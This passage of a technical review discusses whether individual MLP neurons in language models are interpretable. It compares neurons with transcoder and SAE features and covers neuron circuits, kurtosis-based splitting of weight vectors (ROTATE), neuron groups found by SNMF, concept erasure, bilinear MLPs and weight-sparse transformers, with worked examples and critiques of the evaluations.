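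Here, a "neuron feature" is a transcoder feature whose read and write vectors both have a cosine above roughly 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Such features were rare in early layers. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 models, they made up 6% to 37% of all features, depending on model size, but 58% to 83% of feature activations. With larger transcoders, nearly every neuron had a matching feature. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the share of neurons with a match above 0.7 rose from 78% with 32,000 features to 93% with 256,000.

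The 5.7% figure doesn't contradict this result, because Ye and colleagues used a stricter threshold, an earlier layer and a transcoder with fewer than two features per neuron. Still, the low figure is poor evidence that transcoders generally find something different from neurons.

Many of the remaining features may be artifacts of the transcoder rather than part of the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that each had about a million features and differed only in their random starting point. Only 22,000 features appeared in both, and about half of those were neuron features. They also compared how the MLP layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. In later layers, the neuron features alone matched the layer's response as well as the full transcoder did, while the other features matched it poorly.

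### Concepts that no single neuron isolates

Learned features detect some specific concepts better than neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the single best detector of each of 1,500 word pairs, such as "social security", in Gemma 3 4B. For 76% of the pairs, the text that most activated the best transcoder feature contained the pair, compared with close to zero for neurons. Common word pairs far outnumber the neurons in a layer, so superposition would be expected to matter most for concepts like these. But the advantage depends on how the transcoder was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, one training method reached 22% and another only 3%.

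In a second example, a prompt asks for a translation of the Russian word for "red", and Gemma 3 4B activates three neurons in layer 22 that each respond to other things as well. The transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons each, and some of these respond only to "red". When such a feature is active, its neurons' activations form a cluster separate from their activations in unrelated uses. This is a single case, but the theory of superposition predicts it, and a list of single-neuron labels would not show it.

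Learned features also remain interpretable over more of their activation range. In another test, a language model received ten excerpts for each of two units and had to identify which unit a new excerpt belonged to. With excerpts from the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. With excerpts from the full range of activations, neurons did noticeably worse. Neuron features are active only about a third as often as the neurons they match, so they seem to capture the clearer part of a neuron's behaviour, while other features cover the rest.

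Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the model itself represents the concepts that only transcoders isolate. A feature that detects "social security" can be useful for studying text even if no later layer uses that combination.

### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons look better when the comparison is based on what the model uses. Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement by testing how well a small set of units, called a circuit, preserves the model's choice of verb. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has". They measured the difference between the two verbs' logits, then replaced the activations of all units outside the circuit with their averages.

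Suppose the difference is 5 in the full model, 1 with all units replaced, and 4.6 when only the circuit keeps its real activations. The circuit's faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. The researchers also ran the reverse test, replacing only the circuit, which should remove the preference if the circuit is complete.

Circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP layer's outputs, whose 4,096 entries earlier studies had often used as the "neurons" to compare with SAE features. This is partly because the down-projection spreads each neuron's contribution over all the output entries. If one neuron carried the whole signal, a circuit built from activations would need one number, while a circuit built from outputs would need about 3,700 entries to keep 90% of the signal, assuming the neuron's write vector had entries of similar size and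 later layers read along the same direction.

Activations still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features did when Arora and colleagues chose units by integrated gradients, the kind of score that Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons. A different scoring method, RelP, closed the gap. It gives each neuron the score

(a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

where a is the neuron's activation on the sentence, a′ is its activation on a version that calls for the other verb form, and m is the difference between the logits. An ordinary gradient describes only tiny changes and can be misleading when a non-linear function bends. RelP therefore computes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model. It holds three things at their actual values on the input: the number that normalisation divides by, the attention weights, and the factor between 0 and 1 in Swish.

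The only non-linear step left is the product of the gate and linear terms. If these are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each term by its gradient gives 2 × 3 and 3 × 2, which add up to 12. RelP halves both contributions so that they add up to 6. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this study.

With RelP, about 200 neurons (counting a neuron separately at each token position) gave nearly perfect results in both tests. Arora and colleagues used the simplified copy only to choose the neurons and ran the tests on the original model. In Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, neurons again performed similarly to SAE features.

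Shabalin and Piotrowski reached a related result for general text. They kept only the strongest neurons in each layer and trained a linear correction for each layer's output. The resulting model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model built from transcoders, even though the transcoders reproduced the MLP outputs more accurately. Some of what transcoders reproduce therefore seems to matter little for predictions. Without the correction, the neurons did worse on both measures.

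A circuit can be small even if its neurons have more than one meaning. The agreement sentences follow four templates, and a neuron that helps the model choose "have" in all of them could serve an unrelated function in other text.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the top five candidate answers. They picked out by hand 23 neurons whose automatic descriptions, taken from Choi and colleagues, were especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups. The groups match those that researchers at Anthropic had found earlier using learned features in a different model.

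| Group | Neurons | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | yes |
| State | 6 | no |
| Dallas | 2 | yes |
| Texas | 2 | yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | yes |

The researchers steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. This is good evidence that the neurons carry the intermediate step, because the answer changed as expected from their label. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to random groups steered equally hard, since the researchers could choose a different multiplier for each group. The neuron descriptions are also less consistent than the group names imply. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one "Say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un".

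The clearest result concerns neuron 8079 in layer 23, which belongs to the "say a capital" group. Its description mentions the word "is" in statements about state capitals. For most of 50 questions of the same type, scaling this neuron's activation by a factor between 0 and 2 could change the top answer from the capital to the state. These multipliers are moderate and the effect recurred across many states, so a single neuron can have a consistent role that people can describe.

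The 23 neurons are a selection, and another 234 also passed the threshold. Arora and colleagues had already excluded 12 neurons by hand because they appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. These neurons are always active and seem to carry no task-specific information, much like the nearly always active neurons that Balogh found in GPT-2. Removing them makes the circuit easier to read but omits neurons that the model's output depends on.

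Descriptions based on activating texts can also miss what a neuron does in a circuit. In a set of 10,000 addition problems, neuron 10677 in layer 21 contributed to the answer almost only when the sum ended in 1. When a random sum ending in 1 was paired with a random sum that didn't, the neuron contributed more to the one ending in 1 in 99.9% of pairs. According to its automatic description, the neuron responds to "and" before lists, so someone searching the descriptions for arithmetic neurons would have overlooked it.

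Arora and colleagues provide strong evidence that neurons are useful causal units, and they label neurons using the texts that activate them. Their method computes contributions from activations and gradients, and steering only rescales activations, so the result for the "say a capital" neuron would be the same whether or not its write vector projected to the names of capitals. Shabalin and Piotrowski give one example of a neuron for which both what it responds to and what it promotes are readable. This neuron, in Gemma 3 27B, activates on "apology" and "apologies", and the tokens it promotes most strongly include "apologize" and "apology". They found it after using a language model to filter for neurons related to apology and distress, so it doesn't indicate how common such agreement is.

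## Splitting and grouping neurons to recover single concepts

Neurons can be useful for tracing what a model does even if they don't each represent a single concept. If a neuron's write vector mixes several concepts, a researcher can try to split it into cleaner parts, or combine several neurons into a group that represents one concept more cleanly than any of them does alone. A more drastic option is to train a different kind of model whose weights are easier to interpret.

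### Directions from the whole matrix

Singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple terms. For the down-projection, this gives

W_out = Σ s_j p_j q_jᵀ

Each q_j is a pattern of activations across the neurons, p_j is the direction the layer writes in response, and s_j is the strength of the connection. Millidge and Black (2022), in *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable*, projected such directions from GPT-2 onto the vocabulary and found that many of the resulting token lists had a clear theme.

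The method needs no text, but its directions must all be perpendicular, so it can't separate more concepts than the stream has dimensions. It can fail even without superposition. In the earlier two-neuron example, the write vectors 0.8a + 0.6b and 0.6a − 0.8b are perpendicular and equally long. Both strengths are therefore 1, and any perpendicular pair of directions in the plane fits equally well, so the method can't identify a and b from the matrix.

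A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can provide more directions than its input has dimensions. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) applies SAEs trained on MLP outputs to single write vectors, on the grounds that those outputs are weighted sums of write vectors. To erase a concept, the method finds SAE features whose projected tokens match it, selects the write vectors that strongly activate those features, and edits the concept out of those vectors. One risk is that a single write vector may not resemble any of the sums over thousands of neurons that the SAE was trained on.

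### Kurtosis as a sign of a single concept

Avrahamy and colleagues split weight vectors without a learned dictionary. Their method, ROTATE, relies on kurtosis, which is also high for prediction and suppression neurons. If z is a token's score in the vocabulary projection, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, then

kurtosis = average of ((z − μ)/s)⁴ − 3

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of zero. If a vector raises 10 tokens out of 1,000 by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged, its kurtosis is 95. Mixing concepts lowers kurtosis. If a and b each have a kurtosis of 100 and their token scores are independent, 0.8a + 0.6b has a kurtosis of (0.8⁴ + 0.6⁴) × 100, or about 54.

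To test kurtosis as a signal, Avrahamy and colleagues used the concept vectors that Hong and colleagues had found in Llama 2 7B and OLMo-7B. The median concept vector had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo. Hong and colleagues had chosen those vectors for their clear token lists, which weakens this support. Checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B provide better evidence that kurtosis reflects something learned. Kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early in training, mostly in the middle and final layers.

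However, kurtosis depends on how many tokens stand out, not on what they mean. A vector that raises 20 tokens out of 1,000 has a kurtosis of 45 whether those tokens form one concept or two. Maximising kurtosis therefore favours narrow sets of tokens, and many of the directions ROTATE finds are variants of a single word, such as "ride", "Ride", "riding" and "rides".

### How ROTATE searches

Starting from a weight vector w, ROTATE looks for a direction v that has high kurtosis but stays close to w. It minimises

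loss = −λ log(1 + kurtosis of v) + 1 − cos(v, w)

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. The table applies this to w = 0.8a + 0.6b, with λ at 0.3, one of the three values that Avrahamy and colleagues tried.

| Direction v | Kurtosis | Cosine with w | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| w itself | 54 | 1 | −1.20 |
| about 0.95a + 0.30b | 84 | 0.94 | −1.27 |
| a | 100 | 0.80 | −1.18 |

The best direction is a compromise. It is much closer to a than w was, but it still contains some of b.

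The search produces v by reflecting w in a learned vector h:

v = w − 2 (h · w)/(h · h) h

A reflection preserves length, and a single one can turn w into any other vector v of the same length if h is set to w − v. The rotation therefore doesn't restrict which directions the method can find, and only the loss keeps v near w. Because one reflection can already reach any direction, using two made almost no difference in tests.

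Repeating the search from the same w mostly finds the same direction again, so after each search ROTATE masks the tokens that stood out, which excludes them from the kurtosis. In the example, masking the tokens of a would leave b as the next target. Avrahamy and colleagues call each direction a vocabulary channel and extract 50 per weight vector. In a test with 20 channels, 22% of the vector's length remained unexplained with masking, compared with 81% without it.

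Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B has two roles that appear in different channels of its write vector, and a single label would miss one of them. The neuron's activation is positive on technical text about negation or polarity, where some channels promote "negative" and "positive". Its activation is negative on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817", where other channels promote "until", "wait" and "wasn't".

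### How well the channels describe neurons

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. To test faithfulness, they had a language model write 40 sentences that matched a channel's description and 40 that didn't. The channel passed if the neuron's peak activation was significantly higher on the matching sentences. To test completeness, they gave a judge a text that activated the neuron and five channel descriptions. One described the neuron's channel that best matched the text, and the other four came from different neurons. The judge had to pick the description that came from the neuron being tested.

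| Model and layer | Faithfulness, ROTATE | Faithfulness, best SAE baseline | Completeness, ROTATE | Completeness, best SAE baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

ROTATE scored higher in every layer, and well above the random baselines of 0.17–0.25 for faithfulness and 0.20 for completeness. But more than half of the channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test. If the judge guessed whenever no description fitted, the completeness scores imply that a description actually matched about 36–50% of inputs.

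The comparison with SAEs is also uneven. The baselines used the 15 SAE features closest to each weight vector, while ROTATE used 50 channels, so ROTATE had more chances to match a given text. The SAEs were also trained on the residual stream. That makes sense for read vectors, but the result provides little evidence about splitting write vectors with SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

Two simpler methods did poorly on small samples of 20 and 40 Gemma neurons. One repeatedly took the top 50 tokens of the vector's projection as a channel and masked them. It scored 0.10 for faithfulness and 0.04 for completeness, far below the 0.20 a judge would get by guessing, so the descriptions must have been misleading. The other method, FastICA, seeks directions with high kurtosis, as ROTATE does, but scored 0.25 and 0.18. High kurtosis alone therefore doesn't explain ROTATE's results.

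Avrahamy and colleagues chose the layers because their weights were well aligned with the vocabulary. In a wider test, faithfulness fell to about 0.50 in layers 4 and 8 of Llama, and completeness fell to 0.36 in layer 8. They acknowledge that ROTATE can't find components that don't align with the vocabulary, such as those that regulate confidence or track a token's position.

Language models wrote the descriptions, produced the test sentences and judged the matches. The judges passed a statistical test, based on 50 examples per task, of whether they could replace one of three human annotators, so random judging errors are probably not the main concern. A larger problem is that the descriptions also drew on texts that activated each channel. ROTATE finds its channels from weights alone, but the descriptions used more than weights, so these scores don't show that people can interpret them from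 weights alone.

The same caution applies to whole-neuron descriptions. When Avrahamy and colleagues merged the descriptions of 25 channels from each read vector, a judge preferred the merged descriptions to those of Choi and colleagues in 63–69% of comparisons on moderately activating texts. The judge saw only texts that activated the neuron, so listing many concepts gave a description more chances to match, with no penalty for wrong ones.

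### What the channel ablations establish

To test whether channels affect a neuron's activation, Avrahamy and colleagues removed one channel at a time from the gate vector. With v scaled to length 1, the new vector is w − (w · v)v, so on an input x the gate term falls by

(w · v)(v · x)

Each of the 1,000 most activating inputs was assigned to the channel with the largest v · x. Removing an input's assigned channel drove the activation close to zero, while removing a channel that the input didn't match left it nearly unchanged.

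Part of this contrast follows from the construction. The assigned channel is the one with the largest v · x, so removing it will usually lower the gate term more than removing another channel. But the construction doesn't explain the size of the drop. Suppose someone split a read vector arbitrarily into 50 perpendicular parts of equal length, in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, and an input had a cosine of 0.2 with the whole vector. Removing the best-aligned part would typically lower the gate term by only about 5%. The activation function exaggerates large drops somewhat (a fall in the gate term from 2 to 0.5 reduces Swish from 1.76 to 0.31), but it can't turn 5% into nearly 100%. So the result is good evidence that one channel can account for most of a neuron's response to an input. The main experiment lacks a control with an arbitrary split, which would show how much of the separation between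 channels comes from the way inputs were assigned.

Another result makes it less clear that the original weights favour the tokens in each channel. For 20 gate vectors in Gemma, Avrahamy and colleagues ranked the vocabulary by the original vector and looked up the top 50 tokens of every channel in that ranking. The median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the 128,000 or so expected for random tokens, so the original vector barely favours most of these tokens. The paper concludes that channels reveal tokens that ordinary projection misses. About 3% of the tokens were in the top 200, compared with 0.08% expected by chance, so some channels clearly reflect the original vector. Different random starting points led to nearly the same channels, with an average cosine of 0.9, but this stability could come from the unembedding as well as from the neuron. Running ROTATE on random vectors would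 help separate the two.

The researchers decoded write vectors with a method called Patchscopes. They gave the model a prompt in which each of several words appears twice in a row, then replaced the next token's vector with the neuron's write vector, scaled up about 400 times. The model tends to continue with words related to the inserted vector. Removing a channel cut the share of that channel's top tokens in the output by 87–90%. Removing a different channel of the same neuron raised that share by 14–24% on average, but with a standard deviation of 55–60 percentage points.

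The channels of a write vector therefore seem largely separable. Some of the drop is expected, because subtracting a channel lowers the projected scores of the tokens that define it. The test also inserts the vector at the start of the model, as if it were a word, and at an unusual scale. The test thus shows what the model can decode from the vector, which may differ from what the neuron contributes when it writes in layer 18.

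### Groups of neurons that act together

Instead of splitting one vector, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for neurons that are active together. They record a layer's activations at many token positions, make each position a column of a matrix A, and approximate it as

A ≈ ZY

Each column z of Z describes a group by giving every neuron a weight, most of them zero. The entries of Y are the strength of each group at each position. The method, semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF), allows negative weights in Z but not negative strengths in Y, so groups can add up but can't be subtracted. A group's write direction is the weighted sum of its neurons' write vectors:

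f_out = W_out z = Σ z_i w_out,i

SNMF can solve the two-neuron example. The activations are (0.8, 0.6) when the layer writes a, and (0.6, −0.8) when it writes b. If the texts include each concept alone, SNMF can recover these two patterns as groups. The first group's write direction is then 0.8(0.8a + 0.6b) + 0.6(0.6a − 0.8b), which is exactly a. But if a and b always occurred together, other pairs of groups would fit the data equally well. SNMF therefore depends on the choice of text, unlike ROTATE.

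Shafran and colleagues tested 100 to 400 groups per layer in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 small. More than 75% of the groups responded more strongly to sentences that matched their description than to neutral ones, which is about the same rate as for publicly available SAEs. This test is easy to pass, since a group unrelated to its description would pass about half the time.

The steering results are more impressive. The researchers amplified each group while the model continued the prompt "I think that", and a language model scored the text for fluency and how clearly it expressed the concept. SNMF groups beat SAE features in every layer tested, and often matched or beat directions computed from sentences written to illustrate the concept. Part of the advantage over SAEs may arise because some of the SAE features were a random 100 from much larger public SAEs, which may include rarer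 concepts that are harder to steer towards. This can't explain the whole advantage, because SNMF also beat SAEs trained on the same texts with the same number of features.

Groups can also share neurons. In GPT-2 large, Shafran and colleagues separated the neurons common to all the groups for the seven days of the week from those found in only one group, and amplified each set.

| Neurons amplified | Change in that day's logit | Average change for the other days |
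|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −0.8 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −2.7 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −3.1 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.4 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.3 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −1.2 |
| Shared by all days | +4.7 to +6.0 for every day | |

The shared neurons seem to write "a day of the week", and the exclusive ones narrow it down to one day, often by suppressing the other days. An exclusive neuron's description would make little sense without the others. Figures for unrelated words would strengthen the evidence for the shared neurons, since only differences between logits matter.

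SNMF has not been tested at large scale the way SAEs have. Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500 groups per layer, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that systematic comparisons at larger scales remain limited.

### Erasing concepts through neuron groups

A group also has a read direction. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, compute it as the weighted sum of the neurons' read vectors:

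f_in = Σ z_i w_in,i

For inputs of a given length, the weighted sum of the group's dot products is largest when the input points along f_in. The researchers searched for groups related to 18 concepts, such as golf and Harry Potter, and removed both directions from the MLP weights. They also tried editing the embeddings of a few related tokens. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge.

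| Edit | Erased concept | Related topics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 92.4% | 65.0% |
| MLP groups | 43.8% | 75.1% | 58.7% |
| Token embeddings | 45.8% | 85.4% | 63.6% |
| Both | 29.1% | 76.4% | 60.4% |

Removing the groups clearly damaged knowledge of the concept, but it also lowered scores by 17 points on related topics and 6 on MMLU, so the directions contained more than the target concept. Editing at most 174 token embeddings was almost as effective and did less damage to other knowledge. Successfully erasing a concept from the MLP layers therefore doesn't show that the model stored it only there, much as successfully editing a fact doesn't show where the model stored it.

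A concept was also rarely confined to one group. In Llama, an average of about 90 groups across all layers had activating tokens that matched the concept, and each group contained about 144 neurons. Suslik and colleagues often got better results by subtracting more than the full component along each direction. This reverses the component, so the change in the model's answers reflects more than the loss of what the group wrote.

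### Layers without a separate activation function

All of these methods try to explain models that nobody designed to be readable. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, change the architecture instead. A bilinear MLP is a gated MLP without Swish, so a neuron's activation is just (w_gate · x)(w_in · x). For any chosen output direction o, one can collect the weights of the whole layer into a symmetric matrix B such that

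o · MLP(x) = xᵀBx = Σ λ_j (e_j · x)²

The e_j are perpendicular directions called eigenvectors, and each λ_j tells how strongly the layer writes along o when x contains e_j.

In a bilinear version of the Michael Jordan neuron, with Michael as the gate vector and Jordan as the linear read vector, the formula for the basketball direction is

½ ((Michael + Jordan)/√2 · x)² − ½ ((Michael − Jordan)/√2 · x)²

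This gives 1 when both names are present. When only one is present, the two squares cancel and the result is 0. The result would be the same if the layer spread the computation over several mixed neurons, since B depends only on what the layer computes as a whole.

Pearce and colleagues found that a few eigenvectors often explained much of the behavior in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models, and that bilinear layers performed competitively. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), found that adding noise during training and penalising large weights made the features easier to interpret. The researcher must first choose a meaningful output direction, and the eigenvectors must be perpendicular even if the concepts aren't. The exact formula doesn't apply to models that use Swish or GELU.

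### Models with very few connections

A different approach makes each neuron readable by removing almost all of its connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. This sparsity also gives meaning to the individual entries of the residual stream, because rotating the stream would turn most of the zeros into non-zero weights.

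For 20 simple coding tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task with everything else fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error. One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or double quotation mark. Two neurons in the first MLP layer detect that a string has opened and which mark opened it, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses nine of them.

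Gao and colleagues tested a prediction from their explanation of another circuit. To track whether one list is inside another, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should dilute the average and cause errors. It did, even in ordinary models of similar ability, so at least part of the explanation applies to those models too.

Even these models aren't fully readable. Only some units responded to a single concept across all the training text, and harder tasks still spread concepts over units with other roles. The components of the bracket circuit have hundreds of connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of non-zero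 weights and don't expect them to match the most capable models.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight in an MLP layer has a role that people can describe. They set the weight to zero, found the tokens where predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. A good rule must cover most of the weight's effect.

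Suppose removing a weight raises the model's total error by 10 units. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies leaves 1 unit of that increase, so the rule recovers 90% of the effect. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves 8 units, which recovers 20%. The score is 0.8, the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, and passes the threshold of 0.75. A rule also can't apply to more than half of all positions.

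| Model | Training text | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, ordinary | simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, ordinary | mixed text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover non-zero weights only. The two Drori models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Between them, sparsity raised the reliable rate about sixfold. The fall from 12.0% to 0.4% in Pythia shows how easily a search over many rules finds one that fits by chance. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 12–31% for sparse models, but the strictest test supports 15.0% and 9.6%.

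One neuron in the Gao model fires mainly on numbers and has nine non-zero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found separate rules for when several of these weights matter, including rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. "Detects numbers" is therefore an accurate label for this neuron, and its input weights show which kinds of number it combines. The rules don't cover what the neuron then writes. They can also refer only to nearby tokens, so the test would miss weights that respond to meaning.
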